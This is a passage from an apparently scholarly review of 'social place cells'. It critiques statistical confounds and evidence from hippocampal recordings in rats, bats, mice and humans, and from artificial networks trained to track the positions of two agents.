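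A hidden variable can even make a unit look exclusively social. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that represented the probability of choosing one action, in a learner that never computed action values. The standard method classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons because they correlated significantly with the value of exactly one action. They were also related to the other action's value, but the data were too noisy to show it. Similarly, a unit that represents the self's goal may correlate with both agents' positions but reach significance only for the partner's. This would not show that the unit lacks self tuning, so it would not justify calling it a social place cell.

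### Changing the task

Now suppose the partner is always in the opposite half. Unit A, which is on when the self is on the left, is then on at exactly the same moments as a unit that is on when the partner is on the right. Their records are identical, so no statistic computed from those records can tell the two units apart, however much data there is.

Even in less extreme cases, the task limits what a test can find. The information a unit carries about p beyond s cannot exceed the uncertainty about p that remains once s is known. In the corridor, this limit is 0.47 bits if the agents are in different halves 90 per cent of the time, 0.08 bits if they are in different halves 99 per cent of the time, and zero if they always are. The rare moments when they share a half are also likely to be unusual. They may be mistakes or collisions, and a unit that responds to surprise would then look as if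 it were responding to the partner.

The way out is to change the task so that s and p come apart, which researchers can do in several ways.

One remedy is to reverse the rule for half the session. Under the first rule, the agents are in opposite halves 90 per cent of the time, and under the second, they are in the same half 90 per cent of the time. Their positions are then independent over the whole session. Unit A's partner map reverses, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, while unit B's does not change. Reversing the rule does not remove confounds from variables that keep the same relation to p under both rules. For example, gaze remains a confound if the self always looks at the partner. A unit may also change its tuning altogether when the rule changes, in which case neither reading predicts its second map.

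Scripting the partner's movements prevents the partner from reacting to the self, but the self can still react to the partner. If the self responds to a scripted partner by moving to the other half 90 per cent of the time, every number in the first part of the table stays the same. The confound remained in the robot experiment for this reason, even though the robot moved without regard to the rat.

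A random script has a statistical advantage, because the researcher can generate more scripts from the same distribution and check whether the unit follows the real one better than these. Harris calls this the pseudosession method and rates it the most reliable of those he tested. It can show that the partner's movements affect the unit, but it cannot rule out that they do so only by changing the self's own movements, so unit A would pass whenever the self reacts to the partner.

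To rule out these correlations, the researcher has to control both agents. With an artificial network, one can replay the self's path from one episode, overriding the network's own actions, and combine it with the partner's path from another. If two runs have the same self path but different partner paths, any difference between them must come from the partner. This setup is somewhat artificial, because the network's actions no longer determine where the self goes and the partner may pass through it, so the network's units may not behave as they do in normal play.

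Holding the self still is simpler, because with s constant the plain partner map needs no correction for self position. But a stationary self can still turn its head, form a plan or expect a reward. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the observer hardly moves, researchers cannot tell whether a neuron represents the other animal's place in the room or its place relative to the observer. To distinguish the two, they must repeat the test with the self in several locations.

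Zhang and colleagues let their mice roam freely instead. When they removed the periods in which the two animals' movements were correlated, the proportions of the different cell types changed little. They still suspected that some of the cells that seemed to represent the partner's direction and distance, measured along fixed axes, were false positives, because so many of these cells were also place cells for the observer's own position.

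A random design increases sensitivity as well as reducing false alarms. In another simulation, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein mixed the reward conditions at random from trial to trial instead of presenting them in long blocks. The analysis then correctly identified 59 per cent of the true action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5 per cent of the randomly drifting ones, about the rate expected by chance.

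### Controlling away a real signal

A strict control can also remove some of the signal it is meant to test. In the original corridor, unit B responds only to the partner, but conditioning on s cuts its score from 1 bit to 0.47. The missing 0.53 bits are information about the partner that s also provides, so the drop does not show that B is partly a self unit.

Controlling for a variable distorts the result more when the signal causes that variable. Suppose the self sees the partner on the left, unit B activates, and the network uses B to set a goal on the right. If the goal always follows B in this way, B carries no information about the partner beyond the goal, so it scores zero after controlling for the goal. A unit that only copies the goal also scores zero. Timing can help distinguish the two, since B should respond to the partner before the goal exists, but a firm answer requires changing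 B's activity and seeing whether the goal changes.

Some controls guarantee a negative result. If a model includes the self's position and the direction and distance to the partner, it already contains the partner's position, so adding that position as a separate variable cannot improve the model. The negative result therefore does not show that the unit is insensitive to the partner.

Selecting the data can do the reverse and create apparent tuning. If the agents that move independently in the corridor earn a reward whenever they are in opposite halves, a researcher who wants clean data may analyse only the rewarded moments. In those moments the partner is always opposite the self, so unit A, which had no partner tuning in the full record, seems to follow the partner perfectly.

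## Recordings from animals and people

Most recordings of partner-related activity come from CA1, a part of the hippocampus where place cells are common. Depending on the study, 2 to 85 per cent of the neurons there respond to a partner's position. Differences in species and task explain some of this range, but much of it comes from what each study counted as a response and which variables it held constant.

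### The partner's position or the observer's goal

The highest figure comes from Danjo and colleagues, who recorded from three pairs of rats in the T-maze task. The observer's reward was on the opposite side from the other rat under one rule and on the same side under a second, and observers chose correctly on 88 and 84 per cent of trials respectively. The analysis covered only neurons with place fields in the maze. Of the 1,298 such neurons under the opposite-side rule, 85 per cent had activity that depended on the other rat's position in a way that the observer's own position could not explain.

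The figure was much lower when the researchers compared the two rules. Of the 434 neurons they examined under both, 58 (13 per cent) fired for the same side of the other rat under both rules. Another 252 (58 per cent) followed the side the observer was about to choose, and the other 124 did neither.

The figures differ because the first test did not control for the observer's goal. Suppose a neuron fires while the observer waits at the start, but only when the observer is about to go left. The observer waits in the same position on left and right trials, so a model based on that position cannot explain the difference in firing. Under the opposite-side rule, the other rat is usually on the right when the neuron fires, so the neuron appears to have a field for the other rat in the right arm. Under the same-side rule, that apparent field moves to the left arm, which shows that the neuron is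 a goal cell.

Many of the 85 per cent were therefore probably goal cells. The exact share is unclear because the two percentages come from different sets of neurons. The 13 per cent may be too low, since a neuron that responds to the partner but changes its field along with the rule would be counted among the 124. However, Danjo and colleagues found similar proportions when they compared correct trials with errors under the opposite-side rule. On an error the observer goes to the same side as the other rat, so this comparison separates the partner's position from the observer's goal without a change of rule.

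Spike timing gave further evidence. The hippocampus has a rhythm of roughly 7 to 11 cycles per second, called theta. As a rat runs through a cell's place field, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle. The researchers looked for this shift in 78 neurons that were most active while the observer was still at the start. In 75 per cent of them, spike timing shifted as the other rat moved. The observer was not running, so its own movement is an unlikely explanation. However, a neuron that tracked the time since the other rat set off might show the same shift.

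Danjo and colleagues also reconstructed both rats' positions from the spikes. Within a single rule, the average error was about 20 cm for the other rat and 15 to 16 cm for the observer. But under one rule, a decoder can infer much about the other rat's position from the observer's position and goal. A separate analysis pooled trials from both rules and included a control, which estimated the observer's position from the spikes and then predicted the other rat's position from where the two rats usually were relative to each other. Direct decoding was less accurate than within a single rule, with average errors of up to 40 cm, but it beat the control under both rules. The spikes therefore carried information beyond the observer's position. But the control did not account for the observer's goal. A neuron that fires for a left goal under only one of the rules also indicates the other rat's side,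 so it could help the decoder beat the control without responding to the other rat.

### An observer that stays still

Omer and colleagues controlled for the observer's movements in four pairs of bats by keeping the observer on a perch while a demonstrator flew to one of two other perches, about 1.7 metres away, and back. After an average wait of 12.7 seconds, the observer could earn food by flying to the perch the demonstrator had visited. Of 378 neurons, 261 (69 per cent) had place fields on the observer's own flights, and 68 (18 per cent) qualified as social place cells.

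The 18 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because an untuned neuron had up to four chances to qualify. It needed only one of two measures to beat 95 per cent of shuffled records in one of two flight directions. If the four tests were independent, 18.5 per cent of untuned neurons would pass, compared with about 10 per cent if the two measures always agreed. The real rate of false positives was probably lower, because some neurons hardly fired during the demonstrations and had little chance of passing. Still, the case for social place cells rests more on the stability of their maps. For example, a cell's maps from flights when the observer's head pointed right and flights when it pointed left resembled each other much more than maps from different cells did.

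The task always rewarded imitation, so the demonstrator's side was also the observer's goal. No reversed rule separated the two, but the observer's errors could. Before a wrong flight, the observer presumably planned to fly to the other perch, so a cell that reflected the plan should have had a different map on those trials. Omer and colleagues found that the maps for correct and incorrect trials were similar. The argument that the cells did not reflect the plan assumes that the bat already had the wrong plan during the demonstration. If it planned correctly and then forgot during the wait, a planning cell would have similar maps too.

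Their other argument against planning is about speed. In rats, place cells produce planning sequences that run through a route at about 8 metres per second, far faster than the animal moves. In a simulation, sequences like these produced social fields that bunched up near the demonstrator's take-off point, whereas the recorded fields covered the route fairly evenly. This objection would not apply to a plan that unfolded at the demonstrator's pace, but Omer and colleagues point out that a plan synchronised that closely with the other bat's flight would itself represent that bat's position.

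### Weak and negative results

Earlier studies had found much less effect from another animal's presence. O'Keefe and Krupic cite two of them. Von Heimendahl and colleagues let rats interact without any task and found that the presence of another rat affected only 7 per cent of CA1 place cells, which was not significant. Zynyuk and colleagues recorded from rats foraging in pairs and saw only a slight deterioration in the spatial signal. Omer and colleagues and O'Keefe and Krupic both suggest that the effects were small because the rats had no reason to attend to each other's position.

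Mou and Ji (2016), in *Social observation enhances cross-environment activation of hippocampal place cell patterns*, recorded from rats that sat in a small box beside a track and also ran on the track themselves. When a demonstrator was running on the track, 69 per cent of the cells that were active as the observer turned around in its box were also active when the observer itself ran on the track, compared with 48 per cent without a demonstrator. Some of the firing sequences from the track also reappeared in the box, but only when a demonstrator was present. The observers faced the track for about as long with or without a demonstrator, so a change in where they looked is not an obvious explanation. According to Bos and colleagues, the study found no spatial tuning to the demonstrator, so a partner can apparently change which of the observer's own place cells are active without any cell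 tracking the partner's position.

Lack of attention cannot explain every weak result. Bos and colleagues' rats had to watch a small robot to learn which of two wells would give a reward, yet the researchers found no convincing social place cells among 608 neurons. About 128 neurons were somewhat selective for the robot's position, but a typical field covered 34 per cent of the space the robot visited, compared with 9 or 10 per cent for the rats' own place fields, and peak firing rates were about a quarter as high. No neuron had fields for rat and robot that overlapped more than expected by chance, whereas Danjo and colleagues had reported 45 such neurons out of 908.

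Bos and colleagues found instead that the robot changed how strongly neurons fired within the rats' own place fields. The robot followed two routes, one close to the rat and one farther away, and 57 of 223 neurons with place fields fired differently depending on the route. Population activity alone could not predict the robot's position. It helped only when combined with the rat's own position, as expected if the robot mainly changes the activity of ordinary place cells.

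In the study's main result, 26 per cent of neurons carried information about the robot's position beyond what the rat's own position explained. Some of those neurons may have reflected the rat's coming choice of well. The comparison between routes addresses this problem because the choices and rewards were the same on both routes, and 12.6 per cent of neurons carried information about the route beyond what the rat's position explained. However, the two routes came in separate 15-minute blocks, so slow drift in firing rates could account for part of the difference between them.

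Bos and colleagues suggest that their rats lacked the fields that Danjo and colleagues saw because such fields may appear only when the observer plans to run through the same space as the demonstrator. Their own rats stayed in a cage and only had to poke their noses into a well. Bos and colleagues accept that using a robot instead of a live rat may also have mattered.

### Place in the room or position relative to the observer

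When both animals move, researchers can ask which coordinates the neurons use. Zhang and colleagues recorded 2,162 neurons from 18 mice, each of which wandered around a circular arena, 70 cm across, with a cage mate. They made four maps for every neuron and found that

- 42.7 per cent of neurons were tuned to the mouse's own place in the arena;
- 13.1 per cent were tuned to the partner's position relative to the observer's head, such as ahead and to the left;
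- 11.1 per cent were tuned to the partner's distance and direction from the observer along axes fixed to the arena, although some of these were probably false positives;
- 2.3 per cent were tuned to the partner's place in the arena.

Only the last group matches the original idea of a social place cell. The cut-off for each map was the 95th percentile of shuffled data, which about 5 per cent of untuned neurons would pass by chance, so finding 2.3 per cent is not evidence of a separate population. A decoder using these cells located the partner more accurately than one using shuffled data, but the improvement was smaller than for decoders using the other groups.

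The bat results may be less different than they seem. The observer bat never left its perch, so its cells may also have coded the other bat's position relative to its own. Omer and colleagues showed that the maps persisted when the direction of the observer's head changed by 30 to 102 degrees. This is evidence against coordinates that turn with the head, but the cells could still have coded the other bat's distance and direction from the observer along fixed axes.

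The tasks also differ. The bats needed to know which perch the demonstrator had visited, whereas no spot in the mouse arena mattered more than any other. Recording from the observer bat on several perches would help distinguish these explanations.

Training affected the mouse cells too. After Zhang and colleagues taught five mice to chase a partner around a ring-shaped track, the share of neurons tuned to the partner's relative position stayed the same, but the neurons' fields became smaller and a decoder could locate the partner more accurately. In another experiment, a mouse shared the arena with two cage mates, and many of these neurons responded to only one of the two. The maps for the two partners were somewhat alike, so the code seems to depend on identity without being completely separate for each individual.

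Relative coding also occurs with machines. *Navigation in a Space With Moving Objects*, a study of rats that learned to keep away from a moving robot, describes CA1 neurons whose firing depended on where the rat and robot were relative to each other. The sample was small, with 46 cells from three untrained rats and 50 from one trained rat.

### Cells that respond only to the partner

A cell tuned to the partner's position may also be tuned to the observer's own position. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many neurons are tuned to the partner's position with no detectable tuning to the observer's.

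| Study and signal | Neurons with the signal | Of these, no self tuning | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omer and colleagues, place of the other bat | 68 of 378 | 29 | 7.7% |
| Bos and colleagues, place of the robot | 128 of 608 | 46 | 7.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, position relative to the observer's head | 13.1% of 2,162 | 45% | 5.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, place of the other mouse | 2.3% of 2,162 | 22% | 0.5% |

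The figures for mice are slightly conservative because they exclude neurons that also fell into another partner category. Danjo and colleagues could not have found such cells because they analysed only neurons with place fields.

Even these small shares may be overestimates. Neurons that pass a test for partner tuning by chance will often lack self tuning too, which makes them look dedicated. A short recording can also miss weak self tuning. The best candidates for dedicated neurons are 16 of the 378 bat neurons (about 4 per cent), which fell completely silent on the observer's own flights but fired on the demonstrator's flights in between.

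There is little sign that neurons tuned to an animal's own position and neurons tuned to its partner's form separate groups. In the bats, 57 per cent of social place cells were also place cells, compared with 69 per cent of all neurons. In the mice, neurons tuned to the partner's position relative to the head overlapped with place cells about as often as expected by chance. Both results are consistent with many neurons carrying some information about the partner, largely regardless of whether they also have a place field.

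### Occupied and empty landing sites

In the wild, an animal has to keep track of several others at once. Forli and Yartsev let groups of five to seven bats fly freely around a large room and recorded 254 neurons over 46 sessions. The bats repeatedly flew the same routes between a few favourite resting places. About half of the flights ended close to another bat and half at an empty spot, so the researchers could compare flights along nearly the same path to occupied and unoccupied sites.

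How many neurons were sensitive to this difference depended heavily on the controls:

- A regression model that already included the bat's position around take-off or landing improved when it also included whether the site was occupied, for 89 per cent of 162 neurons.
- When the researchers looked at specific sites and required no significant change in the bat's own position, 49 per cent of 135 neurons still responded to the difference.
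- When they also required negligible changes in heading and acceleration, 23 per cent did.

The researchers call the last figure an underestimate, because a neuron may be sensitive to other bats even if the recorded bat also flew a little differently. But it is the figure least likely to reflect the bat's own movements. The signal also differs from a social place field. These neurons responded to whether the destination was occupied, mostly around take-off and landing. A bat about to land next to another may expect contact or a squabble, and measurements of its flight might not reveal that.

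Under the same strict controls, 41 per cent of 142 neurons also responded to identity, firing differently when a particular bat was at the landing site. The analysis tried several target bats, which gave each neuron more chances to qualify, so the rise from 23 per cent for occupancy does not show that identity has a larger effect. Most of these neurons responded to a single target bat at a single location.

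In a 2025 study of a mixed-sex colony of wild fruit bats, Ray and colleagues report that CA1 neurons reflected the sex, social rank and affiliations of other bats, as well as their identity. A mere moving object lacks these properties, but they are hard to separate from identity. If a neuron responds to two particular bats and both are high-ranking males, it will appear to represent rank, sex or both. Telling these possibilities apart requires a colony with enough individuals in each category.

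### Shared neurons and separate codes in people

Chericoni and colleagues recorded 726 hippocampal neurons from 21 patients who were playing the chase game. Each player used a joystick to steer a yellow circle, the avatar, and had up to 20 seconds to catch a fleeing coloured square, the prey. On most trials there were two prey, and the player chose which one to chase. Five players also had to avoid a predator. The researchers used a model that included all the agents' positions and found that 29.5 per cent of neurons tracked the avatar, 26.3 per cent the prey the player went on to catch, and 19.0 per cent the other prey. Of the 176 neurons recorded with a predator present, 33.0 per cent tracked it.

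These groups overlapped, with 10.5 per cent of neurons tracking the avatar and both prey, compared with about 1.5 per cent expected if the tunings were independent. This goes beyond the overlap in bats and mice, and suggests that some neurons in the human hippocampus are involved in tracking things in general. However, the tuning was weak. Among tuned neurons, the correlation between actual firing rates and the model's predictions averaged only 0.12.

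Even if the same neurons respond to several agents, the rest of the brain could tell whose position a change in firing reflects by combining the activity of different neurons. For example, let s and p be +1 when the self or the partner, respectively, is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Suppose that two neurons' activities, relative to their usual rates, are s + p and s − p. Both neurons are fully mixed, but the sum of their activities is 2s, which depends only on the self, and the first minus the second is 2p, which depends only on the partner. If the two activities are plotted as the axes of a graph, changes in s and p move the point at right angles to each other. Codes arranged like this are called orthogonal, and the set of directions in which one agent's position moves the point is that agent's subspace.

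Chericoni and colleagues looked for the same arrangement across all the neurons they recorded. They found the ten directions in which activity varied most with the avatar's position. These accounted for 70.7 per cent of the variance in the avatar maps, but only 12.4 per cent of the variance in the maps for the chosen prey, 9.6 per cent for the unchosen prey and 12.6 per cent for the predator. The codes were therefore close to orthogonal, with some overlap.

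Noise can exaggerate this separation, because two noisy maps look different even if the underlying tuning is the same. The researchers scored the similarity between each neuron's maps on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They also split the data in half to estimate the ceiling that noise sets on this score. Avatar and chosen-prey maps scored 0.13 on average, more than half of their estimated ceiling of 0.22. Avatar and unchosen-prey maps scored 0.04, with a ceiling of 0.21.

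If the codes were completely orthogonal, whatever the brain learned about its own position would have to be learned again for everyone else. In the two-neuron example, a program trained to read the self's side would learn to add the two activities, and the sum contains no information about the partner. To see whether the real codes shared anything, Chericoni and colleagues trained a decoder to tell from neural activity whether the avatar was on the left or right of the screen, then applied it to activity sorted by the prey's position. It was right 73 per cent of the time for the chosen prey and 32 per cent for the unchosen prey, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A decoder trained on the chosen prey scored 26 per cent on the unchosen prey. The researchers interpret the scores below 50 per cent as a reversed code, in which activity that signals left for one agent signals right for the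 other. They interpret the results as a whole as evidence that the hippocampus can apply what it learns about one agent to another.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A decoder that read the avatar's side perfectly from neurons with no prey tuning would still score 73 per cent on the chosen prey if the two were in the same half of the screen 73 per cent of the time. Players chase the chosen prey, so it should often be in the avatar's half. The unchosen prey is also programmed to flee from the avatar, but nobody chases it, so it may well spend most of its time in the other half, which would push the score below 50 per cent. The model that identified tuned neurons accounted for the other agents' positions, but sorting activity by the prey's position does not do so by itself. A fairer test would balance the data so that avatar and prey are in the same half exactly 50 per cent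 of the time. A decoder that reads only the avatar's position would then score 50 per cent on the prey, and any remaining transfer would be evidence of a shared code.

Gaze raises the same problem. A decoder trained on where players were looking scored 79 per cent on the avatar and 62 per cent on the chosen prey, but its score on the unchosen prey did not differ significantly from chance. Chericoni and colleagues note that players usually looked at their avatar or at the prey they were chasing. In the players whose eye movements they tracked, adding gaze to the model barely changed how well it predicted firing. This suggests that gaze does not account for the tuning of single neurons, though it could still contribute to the transfer between decoders.

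In this game, even the "self" was a shape on a screen that the player viewed from above. The study is good evidence that human hippocampal neurons can track several moving things at once, but the self signal may differ from that of an animal moving through a room.

### Living partners and other moving things

As a control, Omer and colleagues tested two of their four bats with plastic objects moved on a pole in place of the demonstrator. In one session, the observer had to imitate the object's route to get food. In another, the observer stayed hanging in place and got no reward while an experimenter moved a different object. Neurons were tuned to the objects' positions in both sessions, so this kind of tuning required neither a living partner nor a reward.

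The researchers nevertheless argue that the hippocampus responds differently to another bat than to an object. Cells often responded to the bat in only one direction of flight but to the objects in both, and the maps for the two objects resembled each other more than either resembled the map for the bat. O'Keefe and Krupic answer the first point by noting that the objects looked the same moving in either direction, while a bat does not. The second point has a similar weakness, because both objects were on a pole in an experimenter's hand, and cells that responded to the pole or the hand would make the two object maps alike.

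The evidence from groups of bats is stronger. Forli and Yartsev moved a Styrofoam ball between the bats' usual landing sites, controlling it from outside the room. Under their strict criteria, 29 of 103 neurons responded to a bat at the landing site and 14 of 86 to the ball, and few neurons responded to both. Mou and Ji likewise found that a remote-controlled toy car running along the track did not have the effect of a live demonstrator. A rat that had never seen the track was as effective a demonstrator as a trained one.

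Other comparisons found no preference for animals over objects. According to O'Keefe and Krupic, von Heimendahl and colleagues saw, if anything, a slightly stronger response to objects than to rats. In CA2, a neighbouring region linked to social memory, place fields changed in the same way for another rat as for a new object. The clearest preference for living partners that the review describes comes from the ventral hippocampus, where Rao and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of cells responded strongly when a rat touched faces with another across a gap. In males these cells were highly selective for females, and objects had much less effect. But this was a response to contact, and the experiment did not test whether it depended on where the animals were.

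A neuron that responds differently to a bat and a ball may be responding to the bat's sonar clicks or to some other difference between them. An experimenter could control for several of these differences by moving an object along a path recorded from a real partner, playing back the partner's sounds and making the object equally important for the reward. If the neuron still responded more strongly to the living animal, movement, sound and reward would be less likely explanations, but smell would need a separate control.

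## Networks trained to track two agents

Nobody knows exactly what a bat's hippocampus has to represent. The designers of an artificial network choose its inputs and the outputs that training scores, so we can check whether training required the network to carry particular information. It did if no network could score well without that information. A network trained to report its partner's position must carry information about that position, so finding it inside the network confirms little more than that training worked. A network rewarded only for reaching food might not need this information. If it carries the partner's position anyway, we learn something about how it solves the task.

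### From two velocities to a distance

Fang and colleagues found their artificial social place cells in one module of a larger system for searching mazes. The module does path integration, which means that it works out where an agent is by adding up its movements from a known starting point. It does this for both agents at once, in the following steps:

1. The module receives each agent's true starting position and heading, coded as the activity of 256 virtual place cells and 32 virtual head-direction cells.
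2. At every time step it receives three numbers for each agent, two for velocity and one for rate of turning. The self's numbers come from its own motion. The partner's are estimates, based on how the partner has moved across the last three to five camera frames.
3. An LSTM, a type of network that keeps a running memory, turns each agent's stream of movements into 128 numbers.
4. The module adds the two sets of 128 numbers together, unit by unit.
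5. The 128 sums feed a layer of 256 units, which Fang and colleagues call the bottleneck although it is twice as wide as the layer before it.
6. From the bottleneck, separate outputs predict the self's place and heading, the partner's place and heading, and the distance between the two agents.

The paper describes step 3 in two ways. In one, two LSTMs run in parallel. In the other, a single LSTM processes both streams, with a learned tag attached to the self's movements and zeros to the partner's. In both versions, the network can distinguish the agents, and the streams stay separate until the addition.

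Training minimises the sum of three errors, one for the self, one for the partner and one for distance. The partner's place error compares the output with a target calculated from the partner's true position p. For virtual place cell i, which has its centre at μᵢ and a field of width σ, the target is

aᵢ(p) = exp(−|p − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|p − μⱼ|² / 2σ²).

This is a bump of activity that peaks when the partner is at μᵢ, which also fairly describes a social place cell. A well-trained module therefore has 256 social place cells in its output layer by design. The units that Fang and colleagues report as a discovery are in earlier layers.

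### Which parts of the result training demanded

Fang and colleagues trained their module to output the partner's place from inputs that include the partner's motion, so it has to encode the partner's position to score well. The module learned from recorded paths of two agents before they connected it to the communication system or the policy that chooses where to go. One criterion for success at this early stage was that distinct populations of social place cells had appeared. Communication therefore cannot explain where the units came from, although the researchers describe them as emerging from the agents' drive to reduce their uncertainty about one another under limited communication.

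That criterion also makes it harder to judge how reliably the units appear. If the researchers kept training, or started again, until a network had social place cells, every network they studied would have them. They do not report how many networks they trained or whether any failed.

Training did not require single units to specialise in one agent. Suppose that one bottleneck unit has activity s and another has activity p. We could replace them with two mixed units, s + p and s − p, and adjust the outgoing weights to keep every output the same. Because the bottleneck is linear, we could mix all the units in the layer in this way. Low error therefore requires the layer as a whole to carry the partner's position, but the individual units could all be mixed. Dropout, which silences a random half of the units at each training step, may favour some arrangements over others, but it does not obviously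 favour specialists.

Fang and colleagues report clearly separable clusters of self-tuned, partner-tuned and mixed units in their scatter plot of self and partner information. If the units do fall into separate self and partner groups, that would be a finding. Their bar charts of average information for each type add no evidence for this if they used the same scores to sort the units.

The evidence for clusters is hard to assess because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the cut-offs between types, the number of units of each type, the bin size or a comparison with shuffled data. As of April 2026, Fang and colleagues still listed the code for this module as a planned release. A graph in the paper shows that the share of specialised units grew during training as the error fell. But many properties of a network change as it learns, so this is weak evidence that specialisation caused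 the improvement.

### What a sum of two streams can represent

The addition in step 4 limits what the bottleneck units can do. Before it, the self's stream contains nothing about the partner, and the partner's stream contains nothing about the self except through errors in the estimated velocity. If both streams track position well, each bottleneck unit's activity has the form

r = a(s) + b(p),

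where a(s) depends only on the self and b(p) only on the partner.

The same-end unit from the corridor cannot be written as a sum of this kind. In any such sum, the activity with both agents on the left plus the activity with both on the right equals the total activity for the two arrangements with the agents at opposite ends. For the same-end unit, the first total is 2 and the second is 0.

The recordings from a stationary bat left open whether a partner field moves with the self or stays fixed in the room. In this form, any bottleneck unit tuned to the partner's position has a field fixed in the room, because b(p) is the same wherever the self is.

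It also gives a simpler reading of the mixed units. Fang and colleagues note that these units are often most active when both agents move, and conclude that the units encode a relation between the agents. This could be true of the mixed units in a later layer. But the bottleneck unit they show can only add a self term to a partner term, and a sum is highest when both terms are high.

Distance cannot be written as a sum of the form a(s) + b(p). If two agents move independently and spread their time evenly along a line, the best such sum explains only a fifth of the variance in the distance between them. The supplement lists the distance output as a single linear step from the bottleneck, which would have the same limitation. However, the paper also shows units in a "relational head", so there is presumably another, non-linear layer in between. Fang and colleagues report that the distance-tuned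 units they later ablated are in this head. Some of these units respond most to short distances, others to medium or long ones.

### Moving one agent at a time

The best evidence for partner tuning, summarised by Fang and colleagues, comes from a simple test in which the researchers moved the agents separately.

| Condition | Self units | Partner units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the self moves | Strong | Weak | Strong |
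| Only the partner moves | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Both move | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Neither moves | None | None | None |

The second condition rules out several rival explanations. The self's position is constant and its velocity inputs are zero, so neither can produce a field that follows the partner. The module also receives no reward signal, and no camera image except through the estimate of the partner's velocity, so reward expectation and a change of view are unlikely explanations, although the animal studies had to consider both. Elapsed time remains possible because an LSTM's activity can drift even without input, but this drift should also appear when neither agent moves, and the units were silent then.

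The activity of the units shown depends on something about the partner. If that something is the partner's position, the units satisfy the second of the four claims, that activity depends on the partner when the self is held fixed.

The last row of the table raises some doubt about whether the partner units behave like place cells. A place cell should stay active when an animal stops inside its field, and a partner unit should do the same when the partner stops. But Fang and colleagues report no activation in any type of unit when both agents are still, and describe the partner units as focusing on the partner's movement. This may simply be because a partner standing in one spot is outside most units' fields. But if every unit is inactive wherever the partner stops, the units respond to motion, or to position only during motion. The researchers could test this by placing a motionless partner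 at many different spots and mapping the activity.

### Ablating the distance units

To test whether the network uses its distance-tuned units, Fang and colleagues ablated 20 of them in the relational head. They compared the network's distance predictions with those of the intact network and of a network with 20 random units ablated, over 50 test episodes per condition. Ablating the distance-tuned units worsened the predictions significantly more than ablating random ones.

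This is evidence for the third claim, that the network uses the signal. But the result is not very surprising, since distance was a training target, the researchers chose units that followed distance, and the output that got worse was the distance prediction. The 50 episodes show only that the effect is reliable in the network they tested, not how much it would vary between networks trained from different starting weights.

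A second ablation removed partner-tuned units from the LSTM layer and impaired the prediction of position. In another comparison, a network without its social place cells predicted the partner's future path about as poorly as an untrained one. It would be more informative to know whether removing the partner-tuned units impaired prediction of the partner's position but not the self's, and whether removing the self-tuned units did the reverse. Together, those results would show that the two groups of units have different functions.

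The larger claim, that coordination requires these units, depends on how the rest of the system uses the estimated distance d̂, measured in grid cells. While the policy is learning, each agent receives a coordination reward. For each partner, the reward is

- 0 if d̂ is less than 3;
- d̂/10 if d̂ is between 3 and 10;
- 1 if d̂ is more than 10.

The agents also treat a partner as within communication range only if d̂ is at most 5. The researchers wrote both rules by hand. An agent that measured the distance with a laser would depend on the laser in the same way.

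When Fang and colleagues removed the whole module, the agents cooperated less well and searched less efficiently. The system therefore needs the module's outputs, as we would expect from its design. But removing the module removes everything in it, so we can't conclude that the system needs the partner-tuned units in particular.

The paper describes no experiment that removes the tuned units and then measures how well the team searches. The unit ablations measured the effect on predictions, and the test that measured teamwork removed the whole module. As evidence that the representations matter, the introduction also cites an experiment in which agents went to false targets after receiving fake messages. This shows that the agents act on messages, but it does not test the partner-tuned units.

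Removing the distance-tuned units would probably make the team search less well, because agents would misestimate distances and so misjudge who is in range. The designers made the communication rule depend on distance, so this decline would not show that the agents had learned to coordinate by keeping track of each other.

### Two agents but no self

Networks trained by Redman and colleagues also track two agents by path integration, but nothing in their task makes one agent the self and the other the partner. Each network has 4,096 recurrent units, which feed their activity back into the network at the next step, and 512 outputs. The inputs are the two agents' speeds and directions of movement. The target for output i is

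D(z₁, cᵢ) + D(z₂, cᵢ),

where z₁ and z₂ are the agents' positions, cᵢ is the centre of the output's field, and D is a bump of activity with a shallow dip around it. Swapping the agents leaves this sum unchanged.

The method for reading positions from the outputs also ignores which agent is which. It takes the six most active outputs, sorts their field centres into two clusters and treats the middle of each cluster as an agent's position. It then matches the clusters to the agents in whichever way gives the smaller error, so confusing the two agents halfway along a path does not increase the error.

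Redman and colleagues used a sum for two reasons. First, an existing theory of how such networks develop spatial tuning assumes targets that average zero across the floor, a property that a sum preserves but taking the larger of the two responses would not. Second, recordings from animals had shown that many neurons respond to the positions of both self and other. The researchers acknowledge that complete mixing is almost certainly an oversimplification.

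The sum seems to have another effect, which they do not discuss. Each network's initial activity comes from the summed place signal at the start of the path. This signal shows where the two agents are, but not which movements belong to which agent. Suppose the agents start at A and B, and the inputs are "one moves left, the other moves right". Either agent could be the one moving left, so the network has to guess unless the walls provide a clue. Some of its errors may come from this ambiguity.

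It is unclear what "partner-tuned" would mean here, because either agent could be labelled the self. If we give the first agent that label, hold it still and move the second, many units will change their activity, which satisfies the formal definition. Redman and colleagues mapped their units' activity against each agent's position in turn and found the two sets of maps nearly identical. The network's task is like watching two balls on a billiard table, where neither ball is the viewer or the viewer's partner.

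There are several ways to distinguish self from other in the network. It could have separate outputs for each agent, as in the maze module, or it could control one agent and only observe the other. Redman and colleagues suggest adding noise to one agent's movements, since an animal usually knows less about another's motion than about its own. They expect this to make the network's tuning more like that of a network that tracks a single agent.

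### How a second agent changes the tuning

These networks have no self, but they still show how tracking a second agent affects the units. Redman and colleagues trained five networks to track two agents and five to track one. They tested the two-agent networks on 5,000 paths in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. On nearly half of the paths, the typical error was below 10 centimetres, a threshold for success in earlier work. The one-agent networks did better, but their task was easier.

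The two-agent networks could also track a single agent to within 10 centimetres without further training. One-agent networks had errors of about a metre when tracking two agents. Extra training reduced these errors, but only if it could change the connections between the recurrent units.

The researchers scored units for three activity patterns found in the brain region that provides input to the hippocampus. Grid units are active at many places arranged in a triangular lattice, border units are active along walls, and band units are active in parallel stripes. In all five networks, tracking two agents weakened the grid patterns and strengthened the border and band patterns. A one-agent network with half as many units did not show the same changes, so having less capacity for each agent does not alone explain them.

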